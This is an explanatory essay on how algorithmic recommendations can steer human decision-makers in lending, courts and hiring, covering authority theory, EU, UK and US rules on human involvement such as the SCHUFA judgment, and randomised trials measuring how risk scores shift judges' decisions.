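# Steering human decision-makers with algorithms: when a decision aid becomes a controller

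## The final say and the power to decide

Courts, hospitals, banks and employers use algorithms to advise people who make decisions about other people. Before a trial, an algorithm may estimate the chance that a defendant will fail to appear in court, and a judge then decides whether to release him. In a hospital, it may estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, and a doctor decides whether to order a test. The algorithm can only provide a number, label, ranking or proposed action, and a human makes the decision and is accountable for it.

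An algorithm that can only make recommendations may still determine the outcome. If a judge releases everyone with a low risk score and detains everyone with a high one, whoever chose how to compute the score has a good deal of power over who goes to jail, even though the judge signs every order. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers have studied how this happens, how to detect it, and how organisations can keep the human in charge.

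### The chain and the parties

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) describe a chain in which an algorithm uses data to produce a recommendation, and a human receives it and makes the decision. They point out that much of the technical work on such systems has gone into making the recommendations accurate and fair. That work leaves out the human's decision, which depends on how the human responds to the recommendation, so a good recommendation does not guarantee a good decision.

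This chain involves four parties. The *adviser* is the algorithm, which makes a recommendation but cannot make the decision. The *decision-maker* is the human who formally makes it. The *designer* is the person or organisation that chooses what the adviser reports and what goal to train it for. The person affected, such as a defendant, patient or applicant, supplies much of the data and lives with the result.

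The designer is often more than one organisation. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) looks at companies that buy a large language model from a vendor and use it for management decisions. The vendor trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, the company writes the instructions and arranges the workflow, and the employee asks the questions. The company can change its own instructions but cannot undo the vendor's training. When Park compared a model before and after that training, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when there was a legitimate reason to. A company may therefore think it designed the decision aid when it inherited the vendor's design.

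Xu and Dean give the example of a loan manager at a bank. For each applicant, the adviser uses credit history, income and other details to estimate the probability of repayment. The manager reads the estimate, looks at some of the applicant's features himself, and approves or refuses the loan. If he approves it, he also sets the interest rate.

### What the manager believes, wants and knows

Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants with a certain kind of file repay and 20 default. Before he gets any advice, the manager should put the chance of default at 20 per cent, which is his *prior belief*. The adviser then flags as risky 12 of the 20 who will default and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 who will repay. Since 12 of the 20 flagged applicants default, the manager should raise his estimate to 60 per cent when he sees a flag. Of the 80 applicants without a flag, 8 default, so he should lower his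 estimate to 10 per cent when he sees no flag.

How a manager acts on a belief depends on how much he minds each kind of mistake. A *utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is from one party's point of view. When there are two possible mistakes, utilities give a simple rule for when to take a risk. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) states the rule for judges and doctors. Let *a* be the loss from playing safe when the risk would have paid off, and *b* the loss from taking the risk when it goes wrong. The risk is worth taking as long as the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the bank's loss is 1 from turning away a good customer and 3 from a default, the cut-off is 1/4. A manager who shares the bank's utilities approves the file if he believes the chance of default is 10 or 20 per cent, and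 refuses it if he believes the chance is 60 per cent.

He may not share them. Perhaps he has watched families lose their houses and considers a default nine times as bad as a lost customer. His cut-off is then 1/10. He and the bank can agree on every probability and still disagree about every applicant whose risk lies between 10 and 25 per cent. This is *misalignment*, a difference between the decisions the designer or adviser aims at and those the decision-maker would want if he were fully informed. It is easily confused with error. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) separates the two by distinguishing a person's preferences from her noisy attempts to act on them. A manager who has the bank's cut-off but treats a 15 per cent risk as 30 per cent is mistaken and would presumably welcome a correction. The manager with the 1/10 cut-off would turn down the same applicant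 without misjudging the risk.

The last concept is *private information*, which is information about a case that the decision-maker has and the adviser lacks. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, a judge learns something from how a defendant answers questions in court, while the algorithm draws on the records of more past defendants than any judge could remember. The loan manager may know that the factory where an applicant works is about to close. There would be little point in combining the decision-maker and the adviser if neither had information that the other lacked.

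### Formal and real authority

Economists studied the same problem among humans long before people worried about algorithms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. The top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

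Their model shows how a person can keep the right to decide but lose control of the decision without anyone breaking a rule. A boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one is so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The subordinate investigates and proposes the project he likes best. The boss can investigate too, which takes time and effort. If she finds out what the projects are worth, she uses her formal authority to pick her own favourite. If she finds out nothing, she sensibly approves his proposal, because he knows something about the projects and his interests partly overlap with hers, whereas overruling him would mean guessing.

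In symbols, let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, *E* the probability that she informs herself, *e* the probability that the subordinate does, and *α* (between 0 and 1) the share of *B* that she can expect from his favourite. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

If *B* is 100, *α* is 0.6 and the subordinate is always informed, a boss who looks into half of the cases can expect 50 + 30 = 80. If she gets busier and looks into only one case in ten, she can expect 10 + 54 = 64. Her results fall by a fifth, while the share of cases the subordinate settles rises from half to nine tenths, so her results alone give her a rather weak signal of how much control she has lost.

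Aghion and Tirole show that overload, urgency and trust each lower *E*. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each. When a decision must be made quickly to be worth anything, her check is more cursory, and if the subordinate's interests are close enough to hers, she approves without checking. She also gains less from investigating a subordinate who is usually informed and mostly wants what she wants. This effect of trust matters for algorithms because an adviser that produces a plausible score for every file resembles a subordinate who is always informed, and in the model the boss has the least reason to check that subordinate. The loan manager with sixty files to clear by five o'clock has all three reasons to check less.

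The right to decide can be useful even to an uninformed boss. In a variant of the model, one of the options under consideration would harm her and the subordinate can prove what he knows, so she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. Similarly, a loan manager could refuse to sign until he sees the reasons for a score, provided that the adviser can supply them.

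The comparison with a subordinate has limits. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has a career, takes perks and decides how hard to work. A scoring algorithm has no stake in the loan, so the designer's aims take the place of the subordinate's private interests. In the model, the boss defers to someone who really is better informed, whereas *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that AI systems can gain informal authority merely because users perceive their abilities as superior. Park, who applies the distinction between formal and real authority to language models, adds that these systems not only make a prediction but also propose an action and give reasons for it, all of which a busy manager can adopt.

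### A test for control

Organisation charts do not record real authority, so one has to look for it in the decisions. The main questions are whether a decision would change if the recommendation changed but the case did not, and whose aims the pattern of decisions serves.

The first question rests on a definition of power that the political scientist Dahl gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" the traffic to keep right has no power over it, because the drivers would have kept right anyway. Dahl measures power as the difference between two probabilities. If a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.98.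 To measure the adviser's influence on the loan manager, one would compare how often he approves the same kind of file when the adviser reports a high probability of repayment and when it reports a low one. If the two rates are equal, the adviser has no influence on him.

If they differ, the adviser has some influence, but that doesn't make it a controller. The flag in the earlier example changed the manager's decision from approval to refusal by giving him true information that he wanted. Advice has to change some decisions to be worth paying for. Dahl's measure cannot distinguish useful advice from control, because he uses "influence" and "control" interchangeably and makes the measure independent of what A intends. He also confines power to relations among people, so on his terms the adviser is a means, and its designer is the one who may have power over the manager.

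The second question is therefore whom the decisions benefit. Aghion and Tirole suggest checking this afterwards as one way to detect real authority. A single approval seldom settles it, because most approvals suit both the manager and the bank. Cases where their aims conflict are more informative, such as applicants with a default risk between 10 and 25 per cent, whom the bank would approve and the manager would refuse. Suppose the adviser estimates the risk for these applicants at 15 per cent but reports 8, and the manager approves them all. The answers to both questions then suggest that he lacks real authority over these decisions, because he would have refused on the true figure and the approvals follow the bank's cut-off instead of his.

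How often a manager overrules an adviser is an unreliable guide to which of them is in control. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates do not propose what they expect the boss to reject, so a low count may mean that the boss is powerful. Similarly, if a designer fits an adviser to the manager's known tastes, the manager will agree with nearly everything it recommends, and his agreement will not show who is in control.

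Recommendations influence decisions in three ways. They change what the decision-maker believes, as the flag did. They also change the consequences of disagreeing. In McLaughlin and Spiess's account, a judge may hesitate to release a defendant assessed as high-risk because she fears the repercussions if he commits a crime. Finally, they change what the decision-maker looks at. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) observes that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives a person sees can shape the decision without any right to approve it. The credit officer in *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by the business executive Tony Bader, faces all three influences at once. He has a risk score, a deadline that makes any challenge extra work, and a system that has already ranked the options and set one as the default.

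### Whether steering is a bad thing

*Steering* means choosing recommendations for their effect on the final decision rather than their accuracy or usefulness to the decision-maker. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes the recommendation in such a setting as a strategic instrument for moving the decision towards the adviser's objective. There is a serious case for steering, although this description makes it sound like manipulation.

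The case for steering starts from evidence that people often decide badly, some of which Xu and Dean collect. Physicians test too many patients at low risk of a heart attack and too few at high risk. One analysis, under assumptions Xu and Dean consider reasonable, found that at least a fifth of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about which defendants will fail to appear. Hot weather and recent losses by sports teams also affect judges' decisions. Accurate advice has not reliably helped. Clinicians who received machine-learning recommendations chose antidepressants no more accurately than clinicians without them, and both groups did worse than the algorithm alone. Risk assessment tools had little overall effect on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. If accurate scores do not improve decisions, a designer might reasonably ask whether inaccurate ones would. Suppose the loan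 manager is unjustifiably lenient to applicants of his own racial group. An adviser that reports somewhat lower scores for that group could offset his favouritism. Applicants from other groups would then compete on equal terms, and would have little reason to care that he never noticed the adjustment.

But the manager or the judge was given the power to decide, and steering takes it away without saying so. He still signs and takes the blame, which is why Xu and Dean raise the worry of "accountability laundering". It is also hard to tell what counts as a correction. Suppose the manager keeps refusing applicants whom the bank would accept. He may be exaggerating small risks, he may mind defaults more than the bank does, or he may know about the factory. All three produce the same refusals in the bank's records. Only the exaggeration is an error, but an adviser that pushes his decisions back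 to the bank's cut-off also overrides his values and knowledge. Xu and Dean, whose model assumes that the human has no private information, acknowledge that separating bias from such information is generally difficult.

Evidence of human error is a good reason to change something, but it supports steering less than it first seems to. A bank that distrusts its loan manager's judgement can tell him that he exaggerates small risks, overrule him openly, or give his lending decisions to the algorithm. To justify steering him instead, the bank needs a reason to think those options would fail. The objection to steering is weakest when the manager has misread a probability and would want the right decision if he understood. It is much stronger when he and the designer want different things, and then a lot depends on who or what gave him the right to decide. The bank gave the manager that right and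 may take it back, but a judge's right to decide comes from the law, and the company that supplies the court's software has no authority to change it.

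## How the law decides whether a human made the decision

In several places, people have extra legal rights when a machine makes an important decision about them. These may include the right to an explanation or to a review by a human. An organisation whose staff sign every decision can cite the signatures to argue that these rights don't apply, so courts and regulators have had to work out when a human's involvement is enough for the decision to count as human.

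### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

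Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if the loan manager signs every refusal, the bank can argue that a human decided and the article does not apply. But under the 2018 joint guidelines of the EU's data-protection regulators, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

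The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

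The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that its score is only a preparatory step towards the bank's decision. The argument has some appeal, because SCHUFA doesn't lend money and so cannot refuse anyone a loan. The court tested it against the three conditions in Article 22. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation did. Third, the decision must have a significant effect, and the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

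This reasoning makes the bank employee almost irrelevant. The court applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no human took part, so the employee's signature could not help SCHUFA. It used the bank's behaviour only as evidence of how much the score mattered, and did not ask how carefully the employee had read the file.

The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have made one and would not have to give OQ this information. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information.

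Under the judgment, whether a score counts as a decision depends on a factual finding, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, points out. The same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it and mere information when it goes to a bank that often doesn't. An agency therefore has to know how its customers behave to know its own duties. The finding also covers only how often refusals follow low scores. It doesn't show that the scores caused the refusals, since a bank might have refused the same people anyway, so a low override rate doesn't prove control.

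### Explanations, German law and the proposed changes

The CJEU said more about explanations in a second credit case, C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. She is entitled to know the procedure and principles behind the result but not the algorithm itself, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. A company that believes the information includes a trade secret can no longer simply refuse to provide it, as SCHUFA did. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company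 must bring the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. A refused borrower might learn that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. That would help her correct a mistake in her file or improve her chances next time. But to find out whether the loan manager made the decision, she would also need to know what he did with the score.

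The SCHUFA judgment left open whether German credit scoring is legal. Scoring that falls under Article 22 needs one of the three exceptions, and SCHUFA's best candidate was authorisation by national law. But the Wiesbaden court doubted that Paragraph 31 of the German data-protection act met that exception, because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide, as the law firm Michalsons notes. In 2024 the German government proposed a replacement that would also have set conditions for creating scores and banned the use of some kinds of data, such as data from social networks. The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended early in 2025.

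In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU rules on data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception, so that a bank could treat automation as necessary for a loan contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

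The member states' governments have resisted the first change and accepted the second. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft negotiating mandate from June, also states that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it, and that an organisation should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position on 21 October. A month later, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own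 position. Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

The change to the contract exception would give banks less reason to keep a token human in the process. A bank could openly automate its loan decisions and offer a human review to applicants who ask for one. This might be better for applicants than a manager who signs everything, because the reviewer would see fewer files and know that the applicant disputed the decision. It would be worse for people who don't know they can ask for a review.

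### The United Kingdom

The UK has already moved in the direction that EDRi fears. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and bring a challenge. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

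Under the new law, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* notes that anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, as in credit scoring. So the more a decision depends on the score, the harder it is to claim that the manager's involvement was meaningful. The act sets no minimum time per case or number of overrides, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

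The details come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. Its established guidance on AI expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. On 31 March 2026, the ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, a revised draft of its guidance for the new law. The draft's definition of a decision, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, includes a conclusion that may "impact or influence actions taken". A credit agency's score could fit that definition, so the ICO may reach much the same conclusion as the SCHUFA judgment, which does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026 and a statutory code of practice after that.

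Organisations seem to need the guidance. The ICO (2026) reports evidence in its draft impact assessment that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to the legal publisher Chambers, employers can either accept that a process is automated and apply the safeguards, or redesign it so that the human's involvement is meaningful. The first option is much easier in the UK than it was under the old law, so employers should be less tempted to pretend that a human's involvement is meaningful.

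### California and New York City

California's privacy regulator has written the most explicit test of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The rules took effect at the start of 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties that include telling people before using it, explaining its use on request and, with some exceptions, letting people opt out.

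A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would have included many ordinary decision aids. The regulator dropped this part after businesses objected that the rules were too broad. A tool can now strongly influence a decision and still fall outside the rules, as long as a human meets the three conditions.

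New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules narrow that phrase, which sounds broader than California's, to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's judgement. In any of these situations, the employer must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance.

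An employer can easily satisfy the part about weight without limiting the model's influence. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by giving 30 per cent of the weight to a model's score and 35 per cent each to an interview and to experience. The interviewers give everyone between 70 and 75 points, and the marks for experience fall in the same range, but the model's scores run from 20 to 95. Interview and experience together can then separate two candidates by at most 3.5 points in the final ranking, while the model's score can separate them by up to 22.5. The model's score determines most comparisons even though it has the smallest official weight, and on a literal reading of the rules the employer does not need an audit.

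### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The act has an exemption, similar to SCHUFA's defence, for systems that only do preparatory work or otherwise do not materially influence a decision. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a company that scores individual borrowers cannot use it.

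Article 14 requires the company that provides the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. And they must be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The act mentions this danger particularly for systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers.

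Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as the loan manager's bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system performs. The organisation must also inform people when it uses such a system to make decisions about them or to help make them. A bank must therefore tell applicants about the score even if its manager makes the final decision.

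Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a separate part of its Omnibus package. The Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the May agreement on a new timetable. The change entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month by The National Law Review. The postponed duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

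### A manager with two minutes per file

Suppose the loan manager sees a score for each applicant, has two minutes to decide and departs from the score in 1 case in 100. For New York's law, suppose he chooses job candidates the same way. No court has ruled on exactly these facts, so the answers below are interpretations of the rules.

| Rule | Likely answer | Can a rubber stamp pass? |
|---|---|---|
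| Article 22 GDPR, score from an outside agency | The score is an automated decision if low scores almost always lead to refusal | Not easily |
| Article 22 GDPR, bank's own score | Unsettled | Perhaps, if the bank can show a real review |
| UK | Probably no meaningful involvement if he looks at little besides the score | Not if the regulator examines what he does |
| California | Depends on what he analyses in the two minutes | Yes, with good paperwork |
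| New York City | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion | Yes, by choosing the weights |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The duties apply whoever decides | Largely, if he has training, authority and support |

To settle the first answer, a reviewer should ask what share of low scorers get a loan, because the override rate does not show this. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have a low score and the manager departs from the score ten times. If he approves ten low scorers, he still refuses 95 per cent of them, which is probably "almost all cases". If all ten departures are refusals of people with good scores, he refuses every low scorer. But if only 20 of the 1,000 have a low score and he approves ten of them, he refuses just half, and the score hardly determines what happens to them.

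Who produced the score also matters. The CJEU's case involved three parties, and the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. A bank that builds its own model can explain it, so that reason for treating the score as a decision is weaker. But the court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on who calculates the score, so a cautious bank would assume that the judgment applies to its own scores too. Even if it does not, the bank still has to show that the manager's review is more than a token gesture, which will be difficult if he only has time to look at the score.

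In the UK and California, whether the law treats the decision as the bank manager's depends largely on how he spends the two minutes. If he checks the applicant's income and debts against the score and knows what would make him change his mind, two minutes may be enough for a simple file. If he only looks for a red or green light, he does not do the analysis that California requires, and he will struggle to meet the ICO's standard. His signature looks the same either way. The bank could write a procedure telling him to consider all relevant information, train him to interpret scores and record that he has the power to override them, and an outsider would still have to watch him work to discover that he never does the analysis. California's rules may not apply to this bank, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law.

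The AI Act is in some ways the easiest law for a rubber-stamping manager to satisfy. Articles 14 and 26 require that he be able to disregard the score, but he can meet that requirement without ever disregarding one. Knowing about automation bias may not help him catch a wrong score. The best argument against the bank is that a person with two minutes per file lacks the "necessary support", but the act does not specify how much time is necessary. Even if the bank complied with the act and the manager had every power in Article 14, the score could still be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, following the SCHUFA judgment.

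The SCHUFA test is harder to pass with paperwork because it depends on what happens to applicants. But it does not distinguish a manager who spends half an hour on each file and agrees with an accurate score 99 times out of 100 from one who never opens the file. California's rules would treat the two differently, if somebody checked. Under the SCHUFA test, a bank could also lower its refusal rate without any judgement, for instance by approving one in five low scorers at random. None of these rules requires the bank to find out what the manager would have decided with a different score or none.

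## Measuring how far recommendations move decisions

To find out how much a score influences the loan manager, the bank has to know what he would have decided without it. But its records show only how often he agrees with the recommendation or overrides it.

### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Suppose a bank's adviser produces a recommendation for every file but shows the managers only some of these recommendations. In office A, the managers make the recommended decision in 95 of 100 cases when they see the recommendation and in 93 when they don't. In office B, they make it in 80 of 100 cases when they see it and in 50 when they don't.

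Seeing the recommendation raises agreement with it by only 2 cases in 100 in office A but by 30 in office B, so the recommendations move decisions much more in office B. Override rates alone would suggest the opposite, because managers depart from the recommendation in 5 cases in 100 in office A and 20 in office B. The managers in office A would have made most of the recommended decisions anyway, perhaps because their files are easy.

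These are net figures, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. In office A, the recommendation might move managers toward the recommended decision in 2 cases and away from it in none, or toward it in 7 and away from it in 5. If a manager can only approve or refuse, the recommendation changes between 2 and 12 decisions in 100. The range for office B is 30 to 70, so the adviser has more influence there wherever the true figures fall within these ranges.

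From 2014, Poland's public job centres used an algorithm that assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles based on 24 pieces of data. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, but the clerk could reject it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely rejected a profile mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared repercussions if someone later questioned a decision. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court had ruled against it.

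The computer probably did determine the decision in many of these job centres, but the override figure cannot prove it without a record of the clerks' own choices. The figure also leaves out what clerks did before the algorithm ran. They had to translate each person's answers into fixed options, such as one of 22 obstacles to returning to work, and a clerk who picked the options that led to the profile he wanted would not need to override it. The figure does not show whether the profiles were right, either. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021), a Polish meta-analysis of the tool, found that it fell short of basic standards for data quality and choice of statistical model.

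### What to measure instead

Comparing the two offices measures the *effect of showing* a recommendation, which is the difference between decisions made with it and without it. From this, the bank can learn how much the adviser, as it now works, affects decisions.

The *effect of changing* a recommendation applies Dahl's measure of power by comparing decisions on the same file with a high score and with a low one. It can be large even when the effect of showing the recommendation is small. The managers in office A might approve nearly all of their good files without help, yet refuse half of them if the adviser began giving those files bad scores. The adviser would then have little influence today, but its designer could change many decisions by changing the scores, so this effect should matter more to anyone worried about steering.

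Neither effect distinguishes a manager who learns from good advice from one who follows any advice. To tell them apart, the bank needs the *share of wrong recommendations followed* and a baseline for how often managers would make the same mistakes without advice. If managers follow 40 of 100 wrong recommendations but would have made the same mistake in 25 of those cases on their own, the recommendations caused a net 15 mistakes.

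### Withholding the score at random

The most reliable way to measure how a recommendation affects decisions is to withhold it in randomly chosen cases. Comparing people who choose to use an adviser with people who don't can be badly misleading. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomised trial of algorithmic advice on prescription drug insurance, in which the consumers predicted to respond most to the advice were less likely to want it. A bank that tested its adviser on volunteers could therefore misjudge its effect on everyone else.

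Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The trial began in Dane County, Wisconsin, in mid-2017. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risks that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even.

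In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the PSA seemed to make hardly any difference. Judges released 705 people on a promise in each group, 74.8 per cent of the cases without the PSA and 74.4 per cent of those with it. There were hints that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men, but only 400 of the cases involved women.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each decision in the same cases with the recommendation. Judges made the recommended decision in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing the PSA and in 75.5 per cent when they saw it. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true figure probably lies between 2 and 10. The PSA moved some decisions towards release and others towards cash bail, but the number of releases does not show these changes because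 the total stayed the same.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the decisions improved. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved if released on a promise. But because the cases were randomised, both groups should contain the same share of people who would miss court if released, so if judges release fewer of them in one group, they must have demanded bail from more of them. This gives the difference in errors between the groups, even though the total number in each remains unknown. In the trial, people whom judges released and who then missed court made up 23.1 per cent of the cases without the PSA and 23.3 per cent of those with it. Counting both mistaken releases and unnecessary demands for bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement.

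Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. It would have made more mistakes than the judges on missed court dates and violent crime, largely by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Greater agreement with the PSA was therefore not obviously good. These results come from interim data, which they use mainly to illustrate their method.

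If a judge tells the defendant about his score, the score may affect his behaviour directly, and the comparison of outcomes no longer isolates the effect of the judge's decision. The design also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't affect how the judge decides the next case without it.

A newer and larger trial suggests that the shift in Dane County was not a fluke. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from written files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the PSA. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the PSA, the judge demanded cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release. When judges saw the PSA, this fell to 46.1 per cent. Overall agreement between the judges and the PSA rose from about 42 to 48 per cent.

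Like the two imaginary offices, the two trials show that a decision aid can have a similar effect on decisions even where people depart from it at different rates. When shown the PSA, the Utah judges departed from it in about 52 per cent of cases and the Dane County judges in about 25 per cent, but seeing it raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places. In Utah, most of the movement was towards release. In the 2026 analysis, whether that was an improvement depends on how heavily one weighs the harm of cash bail against the harm of new crimes and missed court dates.

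### Using a cut-off that already exists

Even when an organisation shows everyone the score, its rules sometimes create a natural experiment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found one in Virginia, which introduced a risk score for certain nonviolent crimes statewide in July 2002. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a tick on the front of the sentencing form recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison term.

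Defendants just below the cut-off are nearly the same as those just above it, but only those below get the recommendation. Comparing the two groups therefore comes close to measuring the effect of changing the recommendation for the same case. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and that their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The comparison covers only borderline cases and assumes that nobody deliberately moves defendants across the cut-off. That assumption is worth checking because prosecutors or probation officers filled in the forms. Albright used a similar policy threshold to study bail decisions in Kentucky.

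Stevenson and Doleac also measured the tool's effect on sentencing as a whole. They took the change in sentences for defendants who were eligible for a score and subtracted the change for those who were not. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The net effect on the chance of going to jail or prison was close to zero.

The 6 points and the zero are compatible because judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones, much as in Dane County. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. The article later published under the same title (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

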